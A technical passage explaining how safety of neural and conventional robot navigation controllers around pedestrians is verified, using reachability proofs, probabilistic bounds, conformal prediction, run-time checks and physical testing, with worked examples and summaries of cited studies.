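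In the main test, Dong and colleagues trained two networks on a million examples to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, an earlier relative of the ORCA rule. The networks imitated it closely, but the safety calculation, which took 11 s, did not prove the pair safe. It found a dangerous region on one side, and simulations confirmed that some states there lead to collisions. Accurate imitation of an avoidance rule is therefore weak evidence of safety.

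For larger groups, ReBAR checks each pair separately, which is enough because a collision always involves two agents. In tests with up to ten agents, each pair took 201 to 322 s. Ten agents form 45 pairs, which would take up to four hours to check one after another or a few minutes in parallel. The agents in these tests had not learned to avoid each other, so the results show only how computing time grows.

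### A pedestrian has no controller to analyse

ReBAR requires a known controller for both agents, and no one has one for a pedestrian. The proof therefore has to allow the pedestrian to make any movement from a permitted set. The dangerous set then contains every state from which the robot's actual command and some permitted movement by the pedestrian lead to contact.

A person standing 10 cm from the robot can step into it whatever the robot does, so the dangerous set always extends beyond the collision set, and a validator cannot prove safety for unlimited time. The validator can still prove that no contact occurs within a limited time, or while the robot is moving (the passive safety defined earlier).

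The dangerous set also depends on how the person may move. If the only limit is a top speed V, the person's possible positions after time t form a disc of radius Vt around the starting point. If the limit is instead an acceleration of at most A in any direction, they form a disc of radius ½At² around the point the person would reach by walking on at constant velocity.

| Time | Radius, speed up to 1.4 m/s | Radius, acceleration up to 0.467 m/s² | Radius, acceleration up to 1 m/s² |
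|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.70 m | 0.06 m | 0.13 m |
| 1 s | 1.40 m | 0.23 m | 0.50 m |
| 2 s | 2.80 m | 0.93 m | 2.00 m |
| 3 s | 4.20 m | 2.10 m | 4.50 m |

Over short times, an acceleration limit gives a much smaller set of positions the pedestrian could reach than a speed limit does, because nobody can turn round instantly. With a limit of 1 m/s², the acceleration disc becomes larger than the speed disc after 2.8 s. People have both limits, so a verifier can use the overlap of the two discs.

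### The encounter under two bounds

The robot in our encounter does not react, so only the pedestrian's movement matters. If no sideways acceleration exceeds A, the greatest possible shift after 2 s is

A × (0.875 + 0.625 + 0.375 + 0.125) = 2A.

Contact needs a shift of 0.934 m, so the encounter is provably safe if the sideways acceleration never reaches 0.467 m/s².

The limit is unrealistic even for our mild pedestrian model. Each random acceleration exceeds 0.467 m/s² in either direction 1.9% of the time, so about 7.6% of pedestrians exceed the limit in at least one of the four steps. Only 2.3 in 100,000 pedestrians touch the robot, so nearly all of the excluded walks are harmless, for instance because the person swerves away from the robot. But the proof does not cover these walks, so on its own it shows only that the probability of contact is at most 7.6%, which is more than 3,000 times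 the true probability.

An acceleration limit of 1 m/s² excludes only about two walks in a million, but the pedestrian could then shift by 2.0 m, so the proof fails. A pedestrian who accelerates sideways at 0.5 m/s² in every step does touch the robot, so the failure is not due to over-approximation.

The result also depends on checking for contact only at 2 s. The robot and pedestrian are side by side slightly later, and a proof that covered the whole pass would hold only for accelerations below about 0.41 m/s². Verifiers for real systems therefore often also enclose the states between time steps.

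### Unrealistic bounds or a robot that stops for everyone

Loose bounds on pedestrian motion can leave a robot hardly able to move, while tighter bounds exclude some ordinary pedestrian behaviour. If we assume people may walk in any direction at up to 1.4 m/s, the passive-safety formula would make our robot slow to about 0.6 m/s at a gap of 0.9 m, and to about 0.3 m/s at a gap of 0.5 m. On a busy pavement, it would move very slowly or stop whenever anyone came near.

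A controller that reacts to the pedestrian can ease this choice, and closed-loop verification can take its reactions into account. Suppose the controller in our encounter measures the pedestrian's sideways distance y and sideways speed w towards the robot's line at t = 1 s. With accelerations of up to 1 m/s², the pedestrian can shift by at most another w + 0.5 m before the check at 2 s. Contact is therefore possible only if

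y − w − 0.5 ≤ 0.566, or y − w ≤ 1.07 (with y in metres and w in m/s).

This inequality describes the backward reachable set one second before the check. If the controller brakes at 1.5 m/s² in the states in this set and keeps the robot's speed constant in all others, we can prove there is no contact at 2 s. When the robot brakes, it stops at x = 2.25 m, too far from the pedestrian to make contact. The proof now holds for the realistic limit of 1 m/s², even though the robot would brake for only 2.2% of pedestrians under the normal model.

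The robot needs a longer sensing range for this, because at 1 s the pedestrian is still outside the 2.5 m map. The proof also relies on the pedestrian keeping the same forward speed. It does not cover a pedestrian who turns and walks straight at the robot or walks into it after it has stopped.

### Smaller sets from likely and recorded behaviour

Another way to get a useful proof is to exclude movements that people are unlikely to make. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) note that robots become inefficient when they have to account for every possible movement. Their method discards movements whose estimated probability is below a threshold and treats the rest as equally possible.

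In one simulation, a robot's prediction model included two possible goals for a person, but the person walked straight between them. A conventional predictor, which uses the exact probabilities, assigned this path too low a probability, and the robot collided with the person. When the predictor used the set of likely movements instead, the robot avoided the person. Tests with a TurtleBot and a human participant showed the same pattern, but Bansal and colleagues report no collision rates.

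The set covers pedestrians only if all their movements are above the threshold, so it excludes a larger share of longer walks. In our encounter, a threshold of 0.467 m/s² excludes 1.9% of accelerations in each step and 7.6% of walks. Over 20 steps, or 10 s, it would exclude about a third of walks.

A robot can also narrow the set by observing the person, but this takes time. In another of their examples, the predictor initially assigned a 90% probability to the person moving at random, when the person was actually walking almost straight. It would need between 3.2 and 11.2 s of observation to assign a 90% probability to the correct behavior, and our whole encounter lasts 2 s.

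Bounds on pedestrian motion can also come from recorded walks. Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, used recordings from a large intersection in Tianjin. They labelled each piece of a walk with a behaviour mode, such as crossing to the left. To compute the set of positions a new pedestrian could reach, they selected recordings with the same mode, a similar starting position and a heading within 45°. They assumed the new pedestrian's velocity would stay within the range found in those recordings. For comparison, they also computed sets from all recordings with a similar starting position, whatever the mode or heading.

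The table shows the average area where the pedestrian could be after 9 s.

| Starting place | Mode | Area using the mode | Area without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-left corner of the pavement | crossing right | 141 m² | 652 m² |
| Lower-left corner of the pavement | crossing left | 179 m² | 868 m² |
| On the crosswalk | already crossing | 415 m² | 1,345 m² |

The sets without modes are about as large as discs for a pedestrian who can walk in any direction at 1.6 to 2.3 m/s, so location data alone gave little benefit. Adding the mode and heading reduced their area by 69 to 79%. The smaller sets could let a car keep driving when a pedestrian is clearly crossing a different road.

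The smaller sets are guaranteed to contain the person only if the robot has identified the mode correctly and the recordings include the most extreme velocities that people in that mode would use. These assumptions often failed in the test data, where the smaller set contained the person about 91% of the time for predictions more than 3 s ahead, compared with about 98% for the larger set at long horizons. Söderlund and colleagues expect better labelling to help, but no recording can rule out that someone will move faster. Conformal prediction avoids assuming that the recordings include the most extreme velocities by calibrating a region to contain the person with a chosen probability.

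### Proving a probability

A proof about reachable sets fails if any collision is possible, however improbable. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead proves an upper bound on the probability of failure.

We can do the same for our encounter by dividing each of the four accelerations into ranges 0.1 m/s² wide, from −1.2 to 1.2 m/s², and assuming the worst value in each range. We then add up the probabilities of all the combinations that could end in contact, counting anything outside these limits as contact. This proves that the failure probability is at most about 1.6 in 10,000. The true value is seven times lower, but this bound is far better than the 7.6% from the single limit on acceleration. Narrowing the ranges to 0.02 m/s² lowers the bound to 3.4 in 100,000 but raises the number of combinations from about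 330,000 to 207 million.

Katz and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft.

1. Divide the states into cells and use a verifier to find every piece of advice the network could give in each cell.
2. Assume the worst of this advice and, for each random outcome, the worst cell it could lead to.
3. Work backwards from the near-collisions to get an upper bound on their probability from every cell.
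4. Split the cells where these worst-case assumptions matter most, and repeat.

In a simplified version of the problem, the first upper bound was 1.0, which is true of any probability. Splitting the critical cells lowered the bound to 0.0268, with 12 million cells. For the full problem, Katz and colleagues proved that two aircraft in level flight, 40 s before they come close horizontally, have a near-collision probability below 4.73%. Their model includes pilots who accelerate the wrong way 20% of the time. Simulations gave slightly lower values.

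For a pavement robot, a pedestrian model would replace the pilot model. The guarantee would then depend on how accurately that model gives the probability of rare pedestrian behaviour, as importance sampling estimates do. A bound of several per cent would be far too high to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 encounters.

### What current tools can verify

Tools for closed-loop verification have improved, though less than those for single decisions. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which applies branch-and-bound to the network and the equations of motion together. It first computes a box of possible states for each step. If the boxes are too loose for a proof, it calculates linear bounds that depend on the starting state, like the earlier formulas written in terms of the starting gap. It can also split the set of states partway through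 an encounter. In two tests, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states the same number of times.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the 12 problems of a 2025 competition for neural control systems, converted to discrete time steps.

| Problem | State variables | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | proved | 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight, first controller | 4 | proved | 0.7 s |
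| Turning a rigid body | 6 | proved | 3.5 s |
| Steering a car to a goal | 4 | proved | 79.1 s |
| Robot navigation, standard network | 4 | proved | 865.1 s |
| Robot navigation, robustly trained network | 4 | proved | 105.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight, two other controllers | 4 | property false, sets computed | 0.3 s and 0.1 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | property false, sets computed | 0.2 s |
| Airplane | 12 | property false, sets computed | 14.6 s |
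| Quadrotor | 12 | unsolved | n/a |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unsolved | n/a |

CLIPPER therefore solved 10 of the 12 problems, and the next best tool, CORA, solved eight. Only six of CLIPPER's results are safety proofs. In the other four, the claimed property does not hold, and the test measured how quickly and tightly each tool could compute the reachable sets. Docking was hard despite having only four state variables, so the number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. CORA was faster on both navigation problems, probably because CLIPPER's boxes fit the set of states poorly when it rotates as the robot turns.

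None of the 12 problems contains a moving person. The closest are cruise control, where the car ahead brakes at a fixed command that the verifier knows in advance, and robot navigation, where the only obstacle is a stationary square. CLIPPER's equations allow an unknown disturbance at each step, which could represent a pedestrian's acceleration, but only one problem uses this option, to change a car's speed very slightly. The results therefore provide little evidence about how large the sets would become with a pedestrian who can accelerate at 1 m/s².

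Cameras make verification harder still. Akinwande and colleagues also analysed a car that uses simulated camera images to brake for a stationary obstacle. Earlier work had divided the car's distance and speed into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, some using only the car's drag, without analysing the network. The other 2,752 remain undecided, even though the scene has only one obstacle, straight ahead.

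### Allowing for errors in perception

A robot also misjudges where people are, and a proof can treat these errors as an adversary. RoVer-CoRe does so with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates the smallest safety margin that could still occur from each state. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest obstacle, with negative values inside it. For a fixed controller, the worst margin V from time t onwards is approximately

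V(x, t) = min( l(x), min V(x′, t + Δt) ),

where x′ ranges over every next state that permitted disturbances and perception errors could cause. The calculation starts at the end of the claim, where V = l, and works backwards. If V is positive, the state is safe for the whole period. The method stores V on a grid instead of enclosing the states in a simple shape, so it can represent two separate routes round an obstacle.

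Lin and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft that steers along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 s if the estimation errors remain within bounds that contain 99.68% of the errors seen in test images. For bounds that contain 99.7%, the original formula was unsafe, but they found different settings that were safe.

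In the remaining 0.32% of images, the error falls outside the bounds. At ten images a second, 20 s of taxiing would produce 200 images, so if the errors were independent, nearly half of all runs would include at least one such error. The proof does not cover those runs, although most of the errors would probably do no harm.

The second test used a rover whose network steers it among fixed obstacles while its position estimate becomes less accurate in the dark. Bounding the network took about 30 minutes and calculating V took 20 s. For the conventional planner that the network imitates, Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 random sequences of errors from each grid point. These simulations missed many unsafe states, probably because random errors rarely push in the same harmful direction for long.

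The grid limits the method to small problems. The relative position of a robot and one pedestrian, the robot's speed and the pedestrian's velocity take up five dimensions. With 100 values for each, the grid has 10 billion points. A second pedestrian adds four dimensions and brings the total to 10¹⁸ points.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

A failed proof shows which states may be dangerous, and recent work uses this information to change the controller. Retraining may introduce new faults elsewhere. Forbidding the last command before a collision is often too late, because a robot that is already moving too fast towards a person has no safe command left.

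*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which looks for an earlier correction. ReachECO works on controllers that divide the states into cells and give one fixed command in each.

1. Follow the reachable set forward until part of it could enter an unsafe state.
2. Search for other commands that would keep that part safe.
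3. If none exists, go back one step and search again, now looking one step further ahead.
4. Combine all the required changes so that each cell still has a single command, and resume the proof from the earliest step affected.

If the procedure returns a repaired controller, that controller is proven safe for the modeled system. The procedure may also return no answer.

A simulated car completed 1,000 random runs without a failure, but the safety proof still failed, with a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 s by changing the commands in 39 cells, several of which the random runs had almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original controller was unsafe there or whether over-approximation had caused a false alarm.

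In a cruise-control task with the car ahead at constant speed, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in about 19 s each when given only the states that count as a collision. It changed about 13% of the cells, and the controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When ReachECO was also given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, each repair took about 2 s and changed 8% of the cells. A rival method that retrained the controllers failed to remove all collisions even in simulation. ReachECO also certified three controllers for spacecraft docking, a task that CLIPPER did not solve with a different controller.

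The method does not apply directly to ordinary neural networks, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main challenge. They did not test it with pedestrians. With pedestrians, the result of a repair would depend on the bound chosen for their movement, because if a person may walk in any direction, braking is the only safe command in many cells.

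## Calibrating pedestrian predictions and checking safety during operation

A proof needs a limit on how people can move, and a generous limit makes the robot slow. A planner can keep smaller margins if it instead assumes a probability distribution for each pedestrian's position. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, use three neural networks that each forecast a pedestrian's position and the forecast's uncertainty, then merge the three forecasts into one normal distribution. To keep the contact probability below δ, the robot needs an extra margin of √2 · erf⁻¹(1 − 2δ) · σ, where σ is the standard deviation along the line between robot and pedestrian and erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function. With δ = 0.001 and σ = 0.229 m from our encounter, the margin is 0.71 m. That figure is right only if real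 forecast errors follow the normal distribution far into its tail.

Conformal prediction is a compromise between using worst-case bounds and assuming a distribution. It uses a predictor's past errors to compute a region that contains the pedestrian's next position with a chosen probability, and the robot plans to stay outside that region.

### From recorded errors to a margin

The usual version of conformal prediction is split conformal prediction, which *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes for autonomous systems.

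1. Train a trajectory predictor on one set of recorded walks.
2. Run it on n other walks and record the distance between each predicted and actual position. The walks have to be new, because a network's errors on its own training data are too small.
3. Choose α, the acceptable probability of a miss. Sort the errors and take the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the radius q.
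4. In operation, draw a circle of radius q around each predicted position and keep the robot's disc clear of a pedestrian anywhere inside it.

The method assumes that the new error and the n recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 values is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). This probability does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the predictor, although a poor predictor produces a larger circle.

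Suppose we have 99 recorded errors for predictions 2 s ahead, and α = 0.05. The rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so we take the 95th smallest error. If it is 0.8 m, the robot needs 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 m between the predicted centres. In our encounter, a predictor that assumes constant velocity puts the pedestrian 0.2 m ahead of the robot and 1.5 m to the side at the 2 s check. The centres are then 1.51 m apart, so the plan passes.

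The rank cannot exceed n, so n must be at least (1 − α)/α. For α = 0.001 we need at least 999 recordings, and with exactly 999 the radius is the largest error among them. Setting α to our encounter's true failure probability, one in 44,000, would require about 44,000 recordings.

A 95% region therefore does not show that collisions happen only a few times in 100,000 encounters. Among 200 people a day, about ten would end up outside their circles. Most of these exits would be harmless, since a person can leave the circle on the side away from the robot, but the lowest bound the method gives on the probability of contact is still 5%.

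### Guarding several moments at once

The circle at 2 s covers only that moment. To cover all four steps of our encounter, we can divide α equally and allow each step a miss probability of 0.0125. The probability of a miss at one or more steps is then at most 0.05, regardless of how the errors at different steps are related. With 99 recordings, the rank rises to 99, so the radius at each step becomes the largest error recorded at that step.

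A less demanding method is to record only the largest of each walk's four errors and take the 95th smallest of these values. Lindemann and colleagues use the same idea in an example where a robot has to rely on two sensor readings. The table assumes that the errors are roughly normally distributed.

| What the margin covers | Radius at 2 s | Distance needed | Predicted distance of 1.51 m |
|---|---|---|---|
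| The 2 s check only | 0.8 m | 1.4 m | passes |
| Four steps, α divided equally | about 1.1 m | about 1.7 m | fails |
| Four steps, one number per walk | slightly over 0.8 m | slightly over 1.4 m | passes |

Using one number per walk makes little difference here because the error at 2 s is nearly always the largest. It applies the same wide circle to the early steps, but the robot and pedestrian are still more than 2 m apart then. In a dense crowd, where someone may be close at every step, the extra width would matter.

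Radii grow quickly with the prediction time. *Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) planned paths for a simulated robot that balances on a ball, using a constant-velocity predictor and α = 0.1. The radius was 18 cm for predictions 1 s ahead and 61 cm for 2.5 s. On new trajectories, the circles contained the obstacle 89.3 to 91.0% of the time at each step, close to the 90% target. Dividing α among all 25 steps to cover them together would allow a miss probability of only 0.4% at each step. The planner avoided every collision in 30 random crossings, but the obstacles were simulated objects, and by the usual formula 30 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of almost 10%.

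### An average over encounters

The 95% is an average over new encounters and over possible sets of recordings, so one particular set of 99 may cover less. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the coverage that a single set achieves. In our example, the coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5, so its mean is 95% and it falls below 90% for about one set in 40. To be 95% confident that our own set covers at least 95% of encounters, we would have to use the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th.

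Even with a perfect set of recordings, coverage is an average over people. Suppose 90% of pedestrians walk straight on and stay inside the circle, while the other 10% dodge and leave it half the time. Coverage is 95% overall, yet the circle is almost useless for the people who dodge. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, saw this effect in simulations of a car approaching a crosswalk. When they pooled recordings from all speeds, the many easy cases at low speed shrank the margin at high speed, and the collision rate rose.

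### Checking again one second later

A robot can turn a prediction method into a run-time safety check by repeating the check during the encounter. In our encounter, suppose the robot predicts the pedestrian's motion again at t = 1 s, from an exact measurement of position and velocity. Under the original pedestrian model, 95% of errors over the remaining second are below 0.155 m, so the robot needs 0.755 m between the predicted centres.

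In the most probable failure case found earlier, the predicted distance to the pedestrian at 2 s is only 0.71 m, so the robot brakes and avoids contact at that moment.

With the conformal check, the robot would brake for about one pedestrian in 6,000, and the probability of contact would fall from 2.3 in 100,000 to about 3 in a million. The bound that we proved for accelerations up to 1 m/s² made the robot brake for 2.2% of pedestrians, so the conformal check interferes far less, but it leaves about an eighth of the contacts. Those figures come from the pedestrian model, because the 95% calibration alone could not supply them. The robot would also have to see further than 2.5 m, since the pedestrian is still 3.1 m ahead.

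### When people react and errors repeat

Pedestrians react to the robot, so prediction errors recorded around a slow robot may not apply to a faster one. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because the planner uses predictions of the pedestrian to choose a path, and that path changes the pedestrian's behavior, which invalidates the predictions. If people ignored the robot, its plan could not affect the prediction errors, and the guarantee would hold for any plan.

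Errors are also correlated over time. Someone who turns unexpectedly produces a run of bad predictions, so 99 errors from one person's walk contain much less information than one error from each of 99 people. Vu and Nguyen took 20 errors from each of 200 trajectories and acknowledge that these 4,000 errors are only approximately exchangeable. Drawing one error per encounter would remove this dependence but require more recording.

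### Adaptive calibration

Adaptive calibration drops the assumption of exchangeability and adjusts the radius during operation. Each time the robot learns where a pedestrian went, it updates

q ← q + γ(miss − α),

where miss is 1 if the pedestrian was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1, a miss raises the radius nine times as much as a success lowers it, so the radius settles where about one prediction in ten misses.

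This controls the share of misses over a long period, but not the probability of a miss in the current encounter. It also reacts late, because the error of a 2 s prediction is only known 2 s later. In our encounter, the correction would arrive at the moment of contact.

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines adaptive calibration with a check on every plan. A neural network predicts each pedestrian's next 12 positions, and each prediction step has its own radius. The calibration update also keeps a running total of past misses. If the total grows too large, the radius becomes infinite until predictions succeed again. The robot then follows these steps.

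1. A conventional planner proposes a path. It treats the calibrated regions as penalties instead of strict limits, so it always finds one.
2. A separate check accepts the path only if it stays clear of every region at all 12 steps.
3. If the path fails, the robot checks a small library of alternatives, such as waiting, slowing down or braking in a turn.
4. If none of them passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

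Under their theorem, the share of steps at which the robot comes too close to someone is at most δ, the chosen miss rate, plus the share of steps with an untracked pedestrian or no certified action, plus a term that shrinks with time. That last term shrinks slowly. If the tuning constant in the formula is 1, the term is still about 0.17 after 10,000 steps. The bound is therefore weak for short trips, and it can hold for an unsafe robot that often has no certified action.

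The regions also widen as the crowd grows, because the score combines the errors for all tracked people. If each of 12 predictions is off by 0.2 m, the combined error is 0.69 m, and the robot has to keep that margin from each person.

Guo and colleagues ran ten simulated trials in each of nine settings, with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians. The robot reached its goal in at least 80% of trials in every setting and had 2 collisions in 90 trials (95% interval for the collision rate: 0.6 to 7.7%). In another ten trials with eight people, two ended in a collision. An earlier adaptive method that treats its regions as strict limits became so cautious that it never reached the goal in time against an oncoming crowd of eight.

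They report how far the radii lay from the actual errors, but not how often the regions contained the pedestrians. They also ran the system on a four-legged robot with a laser scanner and a camera, but give no collision figures. The calibration covers only prediction errors, so the guarantee does not cover mistakes in locating pedestrians with the camera.

### Predictors that know the robot's plan

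Wang and colleagues account for people's reactions to the car. Their predictor, a recurrent neural network, takes the car's planned speeds as an input, so its forecast changes when the plan changes. They divide possible situations into small cells and calibrate each one separately. Within a cell, they assume that the distribution of prediction errors can shift by at most δₚ between the recordings and actual use, and they compensate by using a higher percentile of the recorded errors. For a miss rate of 15% and δₚ = 5%, they would use the 90th percentile instead of the 85th.

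Finding a plan takes several rounds, because a new plan may fall in a different cell with a different margin. The planner solves the problem with fixed margins, looks up the margins for the result, and repeats. If the plan is unsafe under the new margins, the planner returns to the previous plan. One decision takes about 100 ms, compared with 14 to 40 ms for the adaptive method in the same tests.

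The evaluation covered 200 trajectories with one, five or nine pedestrians who moved according to a social force model. The controller succeeded in 99.5 to 100% of runs. The adaptive method succeeded in 92.5 to 97% of runs with a simple model of the car and in all runs with a slightly more detailed one. In a separate test, ordinary conformal prediction gave a collision rate of about 3.5%, and allowing for a larger shift reduced it to 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% is less than one collision in 200 runs, so it presumably pools several settings.

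The margins achieved about their target coverage of 85%. That coverage cannot explain the low collision rate, because a 15% miss rate at each of ten steps adds up to 150%, which gives no guarantee for the whole plan. Much of the safety probably comes from other features, such as the 2 m distance that the car had to keep from people and the frequent replanning.

The size of the shift is also an assumption and has to be estimated. Wang and colleagues concede that it can be large when a pedestrian switches abruptly from yielding to crossing, which is when a collision is most likely. The training data, calibration data and test all came from the same simulator, so the experiment covers changes in the car's behaviour but not a different kind of pedestrian. The study did not include a physical vehicle.

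### Controlling the size of the error

Ordinary conformal prediction counts a pedestrian who is 1 cm outside the circle the same as one who is 1 m outside. Conformal risk control instead limits the average of a chosen loss, such as the distance by which the error exceeds the margin. For recorded losses Lᵢ(λ) with margin λ and a largest possible loss B, it takes the smallest λ for which

(ΣLᵢ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

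If α is 1 cm, the average excess stays below 1 cm. That allows one pedestrian in 100 to exceed the margin by 1 m, or one in ten to exceed it by 10 cm. A validator therefore still has to convert the result into a probability of contact.

In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) apply this to a safety filter. The filter uses a control barrier function, which is positive when the robot is safe. Here, the function is the squared distance to a person minus 1 m². The filter changes a command only if the command would make this value fall too fast. Because the filter has to predict what people will do, Gonzales and colleagues add a margin λ for errors in the barrier calculation. They give recent errors more weight, to allow for dependence over time, and train a small network to choose λ for the current situation.

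The table shows their simulated results, from 500 runs in a crowd and 100 head-on meetings.

| Filter | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: reached goal | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for prediction errors | 38.8% | 96.4% | 16.0% | 100% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% | 0% | 14% |
| Margin adapted to the situation | 3.0% | 84.8% | 2.0% | 78% |

The adapted margin prevented most collisions and stopped the robot less often than the fixed margin did. However, the robot did not achieve the intended 99% safety, which Gonzales and colleagues attribute to errors in the network that chooses λ. They also warn that the method will perform worse if people behave differently from those in the calibration data.

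The theory also requires adding a margin of at least 0.01/0.01 = 1 to the barrier condition to turn an average loss of 0.01 into a 1% failure probability. Around a stationary person, this margin alone would widen the safety radius from 1 m to 1.41 m. The published algorithm leaves it out and applies only λ. Even a true 99% guarantee at each step would allow violations in 55% of runs of the 80-step head-on test, if the steps were independent.

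### Validating, wrapping or replacing a neural controller

In most of these systems, a neural network predicts the pedestrians or sets a margin, and something else steers the robot.

| System | What steers the robot | Achieved coverage (target) | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and Nguyen | conventional planner | 89–91% (90%) | none |
| Guo and colleagues | conventional planner with a run-time check | not reported | four-legged robot, no collision figures |
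| Wang and colleagues | conventional planner | about 85% (85%) | none |
| Gonzales and colleagues | hand-written controller with a safety filter | below target (99%) | none |
| Li and colleagues | neural network | 79–88% in changed crowds (90%) | wheeled robot, demonstration only |

The last row refers to *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* by Li, Guo and Li (2026). They trained a neural controller with a penalty for entering the calibrated regions, which are ellipses because prediction errors are larger in some directions than in others. The trained controller can still steer the robot into a region, so the calibration guarantees nothing about its commands. Li and colleagues also capped the size of the regions, which removes the formal guarantee for the predictions.

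Their controller collided in 2.2% of 1,250 episodes with crowds like those in training, but in 13.3 to 24.3% of episodes with three kinds of changed crowd. Coverage also fell. A validator who had seen only the results for familiar crowds would not have expected either change. At one moment in a stream of merging pedestrians, the ellipses contained only 68% of them, and circles calibrated in the same way contained as few as 52% of people in a crossing stream.

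Engineers can also add a safety filter to a neural controller that is already trained. Li and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind, and the filter of Gonzales and colleagues accepts commands from any controller, although they tested it with a hand-written one. The filter changes how the robot moves and therefore how people react to it, so recordings made without the filter may no longer apply. The validator has to test the controller and filter together, and should report how often the filter overrides the network, because the test gives little evidence about the network if the filter overrides it at most of the steps.

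To validate a fixed neural controller by itself, we can apply the rank argument to whole encounters instead of predictions, recording how close the robot came to the pedestrian in each one. If n exchangeable encounters all end without contact, the next one ends in contact with probability at most 1/(n + 1), averaged over possible sets of encounters. After 999 encounters without contact, this bound is 0.1%, compared with the 0.3% that the 3/n rule gives at 95% confidence. This use of conformal prediction needs no trajectory predictor, and the recordings already include people's reactions to this controller. Retraining the network changes those reactions, so the count has to start again.

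## Testing on real robots and checking the simulation against them

Recording 999 whole encounters takes a real robot and real people. Physical tests also have to check both parts of every simulated failure probability: F(x), whether a pedestrian movement x ends in contact, and p(x), how often people move that way. A team can check F on a closed course by repeating one dangerous movement many times, but it learns almost nothing about p. Watching people on the street gives information about p, but hardly any of them will make the movements that end in contact.

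### From recordings to open streets

Developers generally start with tests that cannot hurt anyone and involve the public last.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data, fed to the robot's software | whether the software detects and tracks real people | how anyone would respond to its commands |
| Virtual reality, where a person in a headset meets a simulated robot | how people react, even in near-collisions | real sensors and brakes, and the fear of injury |
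| Dummies on motorised platforms | whether the real robot sees the danger and stops in time | human reactions |
| Closed-course trials with volunteers | sensing, control and human reactions together | dangerous movements, and people who don't expect a robot |
| Supervised operation in public | how ordinary pedestrians behave around the robot | what would have happened if the supervisor had not stepped in |
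| Deployment | how often failures happen in real use | anything that nobody records |

It is unethical to ask a volunteer to walk into the path of a moving robot to see whether it stops, so researchers cannot stage the most dangerous encounters with people. A slower or padded robot is safer to test, but a slower robot stops in a shorter distance, and volunteers who know they can't be hurt may be less careful. Someone told to swerve also moves differently from someone who hasn't noticed the robot. Waiting for contact to happen by chance in our encounter would take 44,000 meetings on average, or about nine months of full-time work at one meeting every two minutes, and would still end with the robot hitting someone.

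A dummy can follow the dangerous path directly. In the most probable failure found earlier, a drift of 0.934 m, the discs only just touch, so the robot could miss the dummy if the dummy's position is off by a few centimetres. A drift of 1.1 m gives a clearer test because the discs overlap by 15 cm. If the real robot hits the dummy, the test confirms that the failure can happen outside the simulation, but the estimate of how often it happens still comes from the pedestrian model.

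In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to invent dangerous traffic situations, then an optimiser to move the surrounding cars so that they blocked the view and the escape routes. In the simulator CARLA, three learned controllers crashed in an average of 82% of the resulting scenarios. They then recreated two of the scenarios on a closed road and ran each 15 times using a real test vehicle with limited speed. The vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction in 11 of 15 trials. In a left turn across the path of an accelerating scooter, it failed to change course in 9 of 15.

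With so few trials, the 95% interval for the pedestrian failure rate runs from 48 to 89%. Liu and colleagues chose the scenario because it was difficult, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate in normal driving. A late reaction also doesn't necessarily mean contact. The test shows that a dangerous scenario from a simulator can make a real vehicle fail. Measuring how accurately the simulator predicts outcomes would require running the same controller through the same scenario in simulation and on the real vehicle.

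### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

A team that does run such paired trials can use them to correct a much larger set of simulations. Let f be the simulated score of an encounter and Y the real one. With N simulated encounters and n paired trials, the corrected estimate is

average of f over the N simulations + average of (Y − f) over the n pairs.

Suppose a simulated robot succeeds in 85% of 10,000 runs. In 60 paired trials, the real robot succeeds 48 times and the simulated one 51 times. The real robot's success rate in these trials is 5 percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate is 80%. This correction removes the simulator's bias on average if the paired trials are a random sample of the encounters that matter. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 60 paired trials.

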